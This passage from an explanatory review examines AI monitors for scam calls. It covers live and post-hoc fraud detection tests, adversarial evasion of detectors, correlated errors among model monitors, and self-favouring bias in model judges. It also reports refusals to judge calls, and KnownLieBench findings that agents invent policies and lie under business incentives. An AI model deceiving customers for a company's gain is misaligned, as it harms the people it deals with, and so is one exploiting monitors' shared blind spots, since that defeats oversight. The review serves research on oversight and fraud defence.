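- The contact has no authority to act for the landlord or agency.
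- The contact may be a genuine agent but has no control over this particular home.
- The contact hasn't provided enough evidence to justify the next step.
- The contact and the home are genuine, but the payment or documents would go to an unauthorised destination.

Each version comes in three wordings: openly suspicious, neutral and professional. The facts stay the same across all three.

In the live test, a model assessed each conversation at up to five points, each time reading up to one of the contact's messages. At each point, it chose "continue", "verify", "warn" or "stop" and named any problem. Every choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. In the full-transcript test, the model read the finished conversation and answered once. The table shows the live results for 240 fraudulent and 60 legitimate conversations.

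| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened before the request | Named the right fault when first intervening | Intervened in legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 20.8% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

No model explicitly encouraged the renter to go ahead with the harmful step. Qwen would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for such encouragement, even though it never protected anyone.

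Almost every intervention came before the harmful request, so timing hardly distinguished the models. The measure, pre-request intervention, also doesn't penalize acting too soon. A model that answered "verify" to the first message of every conversation would score 100%, and the problem would show up only in its false positives. Llama intervened more often in legitimate conversations than in fraudulent ones, so its warnings were not evidence of fraud.

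"Verify" is also a mild intervention. Claude told the renter to stop in only 41 of the 240 scams. Answering "verify" in a legitimate conversation counts as a false positive, although checking an agent's details before paying a fee is little trouble for the renter. Reporting results for each of the four actions would be more informative than a single intervention rate.

The models often warned the renter about the wrong thing. In 60 of the scams, the contact had no control over the home. Claude intervened in 51 of these but identified this problem in only 16, while GPT-4o intervened in 15 and never identified it. The wrong warning could hurt the renter. In one case, the contact is listed in the agency's staff directory, but a different team handles the flat. A renter who followed advice to check the contact's identity would find her name and feel reassured.

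The opposite also happened in the full-transcript test, where GPT-4.1 mini correctly named the contact's lack of authority in 31 of 60 cases but chose "continue" in all of them. GPT-4o named a fault in all 60 legitimate conversations while choosing "continue" every time, so its diagnoses in that test deserve little weight.

Every model except Qwen intervened more often in live testing than when it read the full transcript. The published differences imply that Claude intervened in 72.5% of scams from the full transcript, compared with 96.3% live. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini were about 13% and 50%. The live models had up to five chances to intervene, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Claude's last live answer alone named the right fault in 79.6% of scams, compared with 63.3% from the full transcript. Its earlier answers may have helped. GPT-4o, however, named the right fault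 more often from full transcripts, so a developer can't assume that a model's score on finished conversations predicts how well it will do live, or even whether it will do better or worse.

Wording mattered most for Llama. It intervened in 32.5% of scams with openly suspicious wording and 17.5% of those with neutral wording, although the facts were identical. Claude identified the right fault 81.3% of the time in all three wordings.

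The low false-positive rates did not carry over to a second subject. Xu and colleagues also wrote 100 conversations about job offers, 20 of them legitimate. Claude intervened before the request in 96.2% of the job scams, almost the same rate as in the housing test, but it also intervened in 85% of the legitimate job conversations, compared with 1.7% of the legitimate housing ones. Llama intervened in 100% of the legitimate job conversations, Qwen in 80%, GPT-4o in 70% and GPT-4.1 mini in none. Twenty cases is a small sample, but the increase in Claude's rate is too large to be chance. A bank shouldn't rely on a false-positive rate that a developer measured on another kind of call.

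Phone monitors also have less information to check claims against. The models in the housing test could compare the contact's claims with official records, such as staff directories and lists of authorised payment sites. A monitor on the woman's phone has no list of who works on her bank's fraud desk. All five models are much less capable than the best current ones, so the comparison between kinds of error is more useful than the scores.

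### From a warning issued to a warning heeded

Xu and colleagues fixed both sides' messages in advance, so the contact never responded to a warning and the renter carried on regardless of the model's advice. Their results therefore count warnings issued. A warning protects someone only if they notice it and act in time, which is harder with the phone at their ear. Google's Scam Detection alerts users with sound, vibration and a notification, and they can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". Those taps could show how people responded, but "Not a scam" would be a poor label for the call, because someone who believed the scammer would tap it too.

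Recent user studies provide little evidence about the best moment to warn. Despite its title, *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* tested only models and left a user study for later. Shen and colleagues suggest that users may see early warnings as jumping to conclusions and late ones as useless. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *I know my data doesn't leave my phone*, studied whether people would accept a monitor. Thirty South Koreans installed a prototype on their own phones. For half of them, it ran speech recognition and scam detection during three ten-minute calls. The calls were harmless and the app showed no warnings. Most people noticed no difference in how their phone worked, though more than half of those with the AI running were less satisfied with how hot the phone got during games.

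Trust was a bigger obstacle. Five participants had privacy concerns even after the researchers explained that the app processed everything on the phone, and one compared it to being wiretapped. Seventeen would recommend such an app to people they considered vulnerable, such as elderly relatives, but 13 were confident that they wouldn't fall for a scam themselves. If people like them leave the monitor off, how early it can warn them makes no difference. Google's feature beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes after that, to tell both people that it is on. The beeps are more honest than silent monitoring, but they could remind users that software is listening.

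*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* describes an experiment that made unexpected calls to 72 people, half of them legally blind, and gave two thirds of them a spoken warning before the scam message. This was the earliest possible point in the call, and the experiment didn't test a later warning. In the version about lower interest rates, ten people answered, heard the warning and hung up. But all three people who answered without a warning also hung up, and nobody in any no-warning group pressed 1 as the scammer asked. The experiment therefore can't show that the warnings prevented compliance, although the paper concludes that they work.

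In its pilot test, one version of the warning told people to press a key to continue or end the call. The four participants preferred a version without this instruction, because listeners might mistake it for part of the scam.

The listening experiment in *SCRIPTMIND* has the best evidence on timing, though it measured suspicion, not behavior. Participants heard a five-stage call from a fake prosecutor and received predictions throughout, a single warning in the fourth stage, or no help. The caller's request for financial information also came in the fourth stage. Average suspicion fell steadily over the first three stages in all three groups, and the groups didn't differ reliably before the request. Among people with no help, it fell from 5.07 to 4.13, then rose to 5.23 at the request.

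The paper's averages are weak support for its conclusion that a single warning produces only temporary awareness. At the fifth stage, after the warning, average suspicion was still 5.63 in the single-warning group, compared with 5.73 for people who saw predictions and 4.43 for those without help. On these figures, a warning at the moment of the request did nearly as well as continuous help. But with about 33 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the earlier predictions.

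A better test would vary only when the monitor warns. Researchers could place simulated scam calls and genuine calls to volunteers, and randomly set the monitor to warn either at the first suspicious sign or only when the caller makes the request. Each volunteer would need to receive several calls over a few months, because early warnings will more often be wrong, and people who have seen a few false warnings may ignore the next one.

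## Where does the comparison with human scammers break down when the caller or the monitor is a model?

If an AI voice replaces the man in the invented bank call and speaks the same lines, the lessons from human scammers apply almost unchanged. The woman stands to lose the same money, and a monitor has to infer the same deception from the same conversation. Scam calls are still a tiny share of all calls, and most labels still come from people who noticed the fraud and complained. The formula for precision doesn't depend on who is speaking, and neither does verification bias or the need to keep scripts from the training data out of the test.

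The comparison weakens when callers change tactics because of the monitor, when thousands of phones run the same model, when the model declines to answer, or when an AI caller says something false that nobody told it to say.

### Callers who react to the monitor

Some scams change for reasons unrelated to detection, as when the recruitment scammers followed a fashion among jobseekers. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied the changes an opponent makes in response to the detector. They argue that ordinary methods for handling changing data don't cover this case, because they allow for change over time but not for change caused by the detector.

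In one model of spam detection, a filter and a spammer play a game against each other. The filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags a message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer gains a fixed amount from each message that gets through, but loses something for each word he changes. He looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than his gain.

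Dalvi and colleagues simulated this with 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The simulated spammer could add or replace up to 20 words in each message. They built a second filter that predicts how such a spammer would change a message, and checks whether an innocent-looking message could be altered spam. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails each filter missed.

| Spammer's tactic | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the tactic |
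|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of the spam to catching none of it, although the filter itself hadn't changed.

The total collapse is close to a worst case because the simulated spammer knew every word's score, which a real one would have to guess. The better filter's recovery is close to a best case, since it knew the spammer's costs and faced exactly the tactic it was built for. When the simulation ran for many rounds with added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer had used became suspicious, so he dropped them, which made them useful again later. A monitor tested just after an update could likewise perform much better than it would one round later.

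The theory also suggests which evidence will stay useful as scammers adapt. A spammer won't change a message so much that it no longer sells the product. Similarly, the man in the bank call can easily stop saying "fraud desk", but he can't stop asking for the six-digit code unless he finds another way into the account. A monitor that relies on that request is therefore harder to evade than one that relies on his greeting.

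AI callers probably reduce that expense. A scam centre that changes its script has to retrain its staff, whereas the operator of an AI caller can edit one set of instructions. In the game, more changes become worthwhile because each one costs less and brings the same gain. This is an inference from a model of email, and nobody has measured the effect on phone calls.

A language model also differs from a word-scoring filter in that the speech it judges can change how it judges. Recordings made before a monitor existed contain no attempts to influence it, so a good score on them shows how the monitor performs against callers who don't know it is there.

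### Thousands of copies of one listener

People react differently to the same scam call, whereas copies of one monitor mostly reach the same verdict, although a model's verdict can vary between runs. If a monitor misses one script in ten, its recall is 90% when scammers use all the scripts equally. But if a scammer notices which script gets through and uses it for every call, the monitor will catch almost none of his calls on any phone that runs it.

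Adding a second monitor helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula. If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of scam calls, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each miss 10% of scam calls, both will miss 1% + 9% × ρ of the calls, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1% if their misses are independent and 10% if they are identical.

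Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between two models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 between models from different families. Those correlations would give the two monitors above joint miss rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. In the study itself, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not reliably reduce joint misses.

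Improving each monitor's accuracy helps more. If each missed 5% of scam calls instead of 10%, about 2% would get past both, even at the higher correlation of 0.36. A second monitor also adds its own false alarms.

Larger panels are no cure either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts that into a number of independent votes:

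9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another dataset, the majority vote was 6.5 points less accurate than the best model. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

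That study counted the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" could be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. When several models are used to label calls, a unanimous verdict may therefore still be wrong.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong,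 they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors.

The 87% and 60% figures don't apply to fraud detection, because two monitors that are both wrong always agree when there are only two possible verdicts. The important figure is how often both are wrong, and none of these studies measured that on phone calls. A phone company could measure it by running two monitors on the same confirmed scam calls and counting the calls both missed.

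### A model that judges a similar model

The monitor and the AI caller could also be built on the same model or similar ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for real differences in accuracy. The leaderboard study suggests that one reason is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

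An AI caller could say something false by mistake rather than to deceive, and a monitor that makes the same mistake could miss it. For example, if an AI agent misstates a customer's right to a refund and the monitor's information is wrong in the same way, the monitor has no basis for flagging the statement. It could still recognise a request for a security code.

The evidence that models favour their own work because it is their own is weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how readily a model voted for its own wrong answer and for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Under this test, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. Many of the models had apparently been unsure about hard questions, whichever model wrote the answer.

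*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge selections of story constraints instead of prose. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made each selection. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Telling a monitor which model is on the call could therefore change its verdict.

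In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that stating authorship outright had little effect. But in their tests on code and computer use, models rated the same action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. The two studies used very different tasks, so both could be right. The earlier-turn result is more relevant to an AI that both answers the phone and monitors the call. If asked whether it should have given the caller an account number, it would be judging its own earlier turn. A separate monitor that reads the transcript afresh avoids this.

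### Calls the model refuses to judge

Models sometimes refuse to process a call because the caller is rude, which a person hired to listen for fraud would rarely do. In Turkish tests by Eren and colleagues, seven models judged 50 scam calls and 50 benign ones from YouTube. Some models refused to process audio that contained profanity, extortion or police impersonation, but they seldom refused the same words as text.

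The researchers counted refusals as missed scams and attributed most of the gap between audio and text to them. The published recall figures imply 17 misses in 350 judgements of scam audio, compared with six for automatic transcripts and four for corrected ones. The researchers didn't report how many of the 17 were refusals.

The number of refusals could greatly change the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model on audio. It caught 44 of the 50 scams, a recall of 0.88. If all six misses were refusals and the tester left them out, recall would be 44 out of 44, or 1.00. If four were refusals, it would be 44 out of 46, or 0.96. For the woman holding the phone, 0.88 is the right figure, because a monitor that refuses to judge a call gives her no warning. A developer deciding what to fix needs separate counts of refusals and wrong verdicts, because they are different faults.

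Refusals can't be the whole explanation. Eren and colleagues describe them as a problem in every model family, but GPT-4o, the only model tested from its family, had a recall of 1.00 on audio. It therefore can't have refused any of the scam calls. The precision figures also imply six false alarms on benign audio, across three models, and none on transcripts. A refusal counted as "no scam detected" can't produce a false alarm, so some models evidently also misunderstood the audio.

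Treating every refusal as an alarm would catch the scams the model refuses to judge, but it would also flag any legitimate call the model refuses, such as one from an angry customer who swears. The study doesn't report how often models refused benign calls. If the researchers counted those refusals as "not a scam", they marked the models correct on calls the models never judged.

Refusals are also concentrated in particular types of scam. A monitor with an overall recall of 0.88 misses 12% of scam calls, but it could miss a much larger share of calls from fake police officers, who rely on intimidation. Two monitors behind the same company's content filter might refuse the same calls, which would be another source of shared errors. The company could also change the filter without telling users, so the refusal rate could change even if the monitor's instructions stay the same.

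### False claims without a fraudster

Researchers who study human scam calls can usually assume that the caller means to deceive. An AI caller may mislead someone even though no person planned it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested this with KnownLieBench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in text that covers eight areas, including refunds, insurance claims and debt collection.

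In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and they score only the cases it answers correctly. This rules out ignorance of the entitlement, though not mistakes about other things, such as fees. The model then plays the company's agent, with private instructions that give it a business reason to prefer another outcome but don't tell it to lie. In a separate version, the instructions tell it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

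Across 18 models, agents made false claims in about 25% of conversations when they had only the business incentive and in 69% when they were instructed to lie. With the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of its conversations. Outside debt collection, most lies in the study involved an invented company policy.

It is unclear whether training makes this worse. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulations and warned of the same risk when developers train agents to maximise financial gain. In KnownLieBench, training small models to favour the company didn't significantly increase their lying. Rewarding successful deception didn't make the models lie more often under the business incentive, but it made their lies in the honest control conversations more likely to succeed.

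Agents that could behave this way already make phone calls. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls. A subscriber might ask such an agent to get a cheaper broadband deal, and the agent might invent a better offer from a rival company. This would fit the definition of a scam call, because the agent used deception to obtain money, but neither the subscriber nor the agent's maker would have asked it to lie.

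The correct label for such a call depends on what the label is meant to record. The table compares three possibilities for invented calls.

| Call | Did a person intend fraud? | Did the caller make a false claim? | Did the caller ask for money, access or sensitive information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake fraud desk asks for a security code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The woman hangs up before the fake fraud desk asks | Yes | Yes | No |
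| An AI agent invents a rival offer to get a discount | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent invents a rule to refuse a refund | No | Yes | No |
| A clinic's AI asks for a card number to settle a real bill | No | No | Yes |

Labeling conversations by what the company intended can give quite different results from labeling them by whether they contain false claims. Suppose a test set has 1,000 KnownLieBench conversations with only the business incentive and 1,000 with the instruction to lie. Based on intent, only the second group would be labeled deceptive. Based on false claims, about 250 of the first group and 690 of the second would be. The labels would differ for about 560 of the 2,000 conversations, or 28%.

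A monitor on the woman's phone can detect a request, so labels based on requests are the easiest to apply consistently, but on their own they would count the clinic as a scam. Labels based on false claims need something to check the claims against. The KnownLieBench judge had the written policy and the customer's record, but a phone monitor usually has neither. Intent is the hardest to judge from a call, and it matters most when somebody has to decide whether to block a company or prosecute a person. A test set that records requests, false claims and intent separately lets each user choose which definition of a scam to apply, which isn't possible if it stores only "scam" or "not a scam".

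### Evidence that scam researchers lacked

If an AI answers a scam call and gives away an account number, the fraud may go unreported, because the AI has no money of its own to recover and its owner may never learn of the call. Labels based on complaints could therefore be even less complete than they are when people answer.

KnownLieBench shows how misleading complaint counts could be. The researchers gave the simulated customer, itself an AI, low, medium or high trust in the company's agent. Under the business incentive, the 11 models that lied most made false claims at a rate near 38% at every trust level. But customers with low trust detected 72% of the lies, and customers with high trust only 32%. If every customer who detected a lie had complained, the suspicious customers would have made about 27 complaints per 100 conversations and the trusting ones 12, even though the agents lied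 equally often. The customer's behaviour followed rules the researchers wrote, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to people or to other AI answerers.

The platform that runs an AI caller or answerer may hold records that no honeypot could collect. These could include the agent's instructions, the complete conversation, and any actions it took, such as issuing a refund. In KnownLieBench, the researchers saw the agent's private instructions, but the simulated customer and the judge did not. The instructions let the researchers separate lies that the company ordered from lies that it only made profitable, which can sound identical in a recording.

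Logs would also let a platform audit a random sample of all its calls. A reviewer would still have to check which claims in the calls were true, and that reviewer should come from outside the platform because the platform would have a commercial interest in the result. But a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no logs with any platform, so platform records could cover ordinary companies' agents well and still contain very little about serious fraudsters.

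### Playing the same call twice

A model can judge the same recording any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a person who has heard a scam call remembers it and can't be fairly tested on it again. Testers can therefore compare two versions of a monitor, or one monitor with different instructions, on identical calls.

Testing two versions of a monitor on the same calls makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the old version catches 800 of 1,000 scam calls and the new one catches 830. If each version judged a different set of 1,000 calls, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about one time in 12. If both judged the same calls, the tester can ignore the calls on which they agree. Say they disagree on 50, of which the new version catches 40 and the old one 10. Two equally good versions would split those 50 calls that unevenly less than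 once in 10,000 tests.

The Turkish study used this design, giving every model each call in three forms, but it published only totals. Flash-Lite missed six scams as audio and one as an automatic transcript. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time if that one was also among the six, and about 13% of the time if it wasn't. Readers could tell which figure applies if the study had published each verdict, but either way the evidence that this model does worse on audio is suggestive at best.

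Replays can also show whether a finding depends on the wording of the instructions. Kohli reran the same 1,000 items with a reworded prompt, with the answer options reversed, and with more randomness in the models' answers. The panel was worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes each time.

These comparisons require the tester to use the same version of the model in both runs. If the provider updates the model between runs, the update could explain a difference in the results, so the tester should record the version and repeat some of the old calls to check whether the model's behavior has changed.

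But a replayed caller can't react, and neither could the fixed contacts in *Beyond Detection*. A replay can therefore show that a new version is better against last year's scammers, but not how this year's will respond. Fixed examples can also make a model that monitors itself look better than it is. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias towards its own actions was strongest when it had actually just produced them, and much weaker or absent when they came from elsewhere.

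### Differences of degree

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Scam centres share scripts, so their calls also closely resemble one another, and their managers change the script when it stops working. Human listeners make some of the same mistakes as model monitors.

People and models both make shared errors, and the difference is largely one of degree. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same three datasets. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The same formula converts correlations into independent votes for people and models, but higher correlations limit the benefit of adding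 more models. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6 independent votes, whereas the limit for Kohli's human annotators is between six and 12.

Shared scripts are a weaker reason to compare human scammers with copied models. Two workers at a scam centre can read from the same page and still differ in accent, patience and skill, and some technical-support scammers improvise much of their evidence. Scripts also make only the callers more alike. Copied models are a greater concern on the listener's side, because they are more uniform than human targets have ever been, and one blind spot can affect every customer at once.

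Human callers also make false claims when no fraudster is involved, as when a salesperson on commission exaggerates without a manager's instruction. Such claims seem new because research on phone fraud mostly left these salespeople out. Honeypot researchers classified aggressive marketing as spam, and police files contain reported crimes. The closest human evidence for a company's AI agent that makes misleading claims when given a sales target would come from studies of mis-selling, in which the caller works for a real business and the customer really does owe or buy something.
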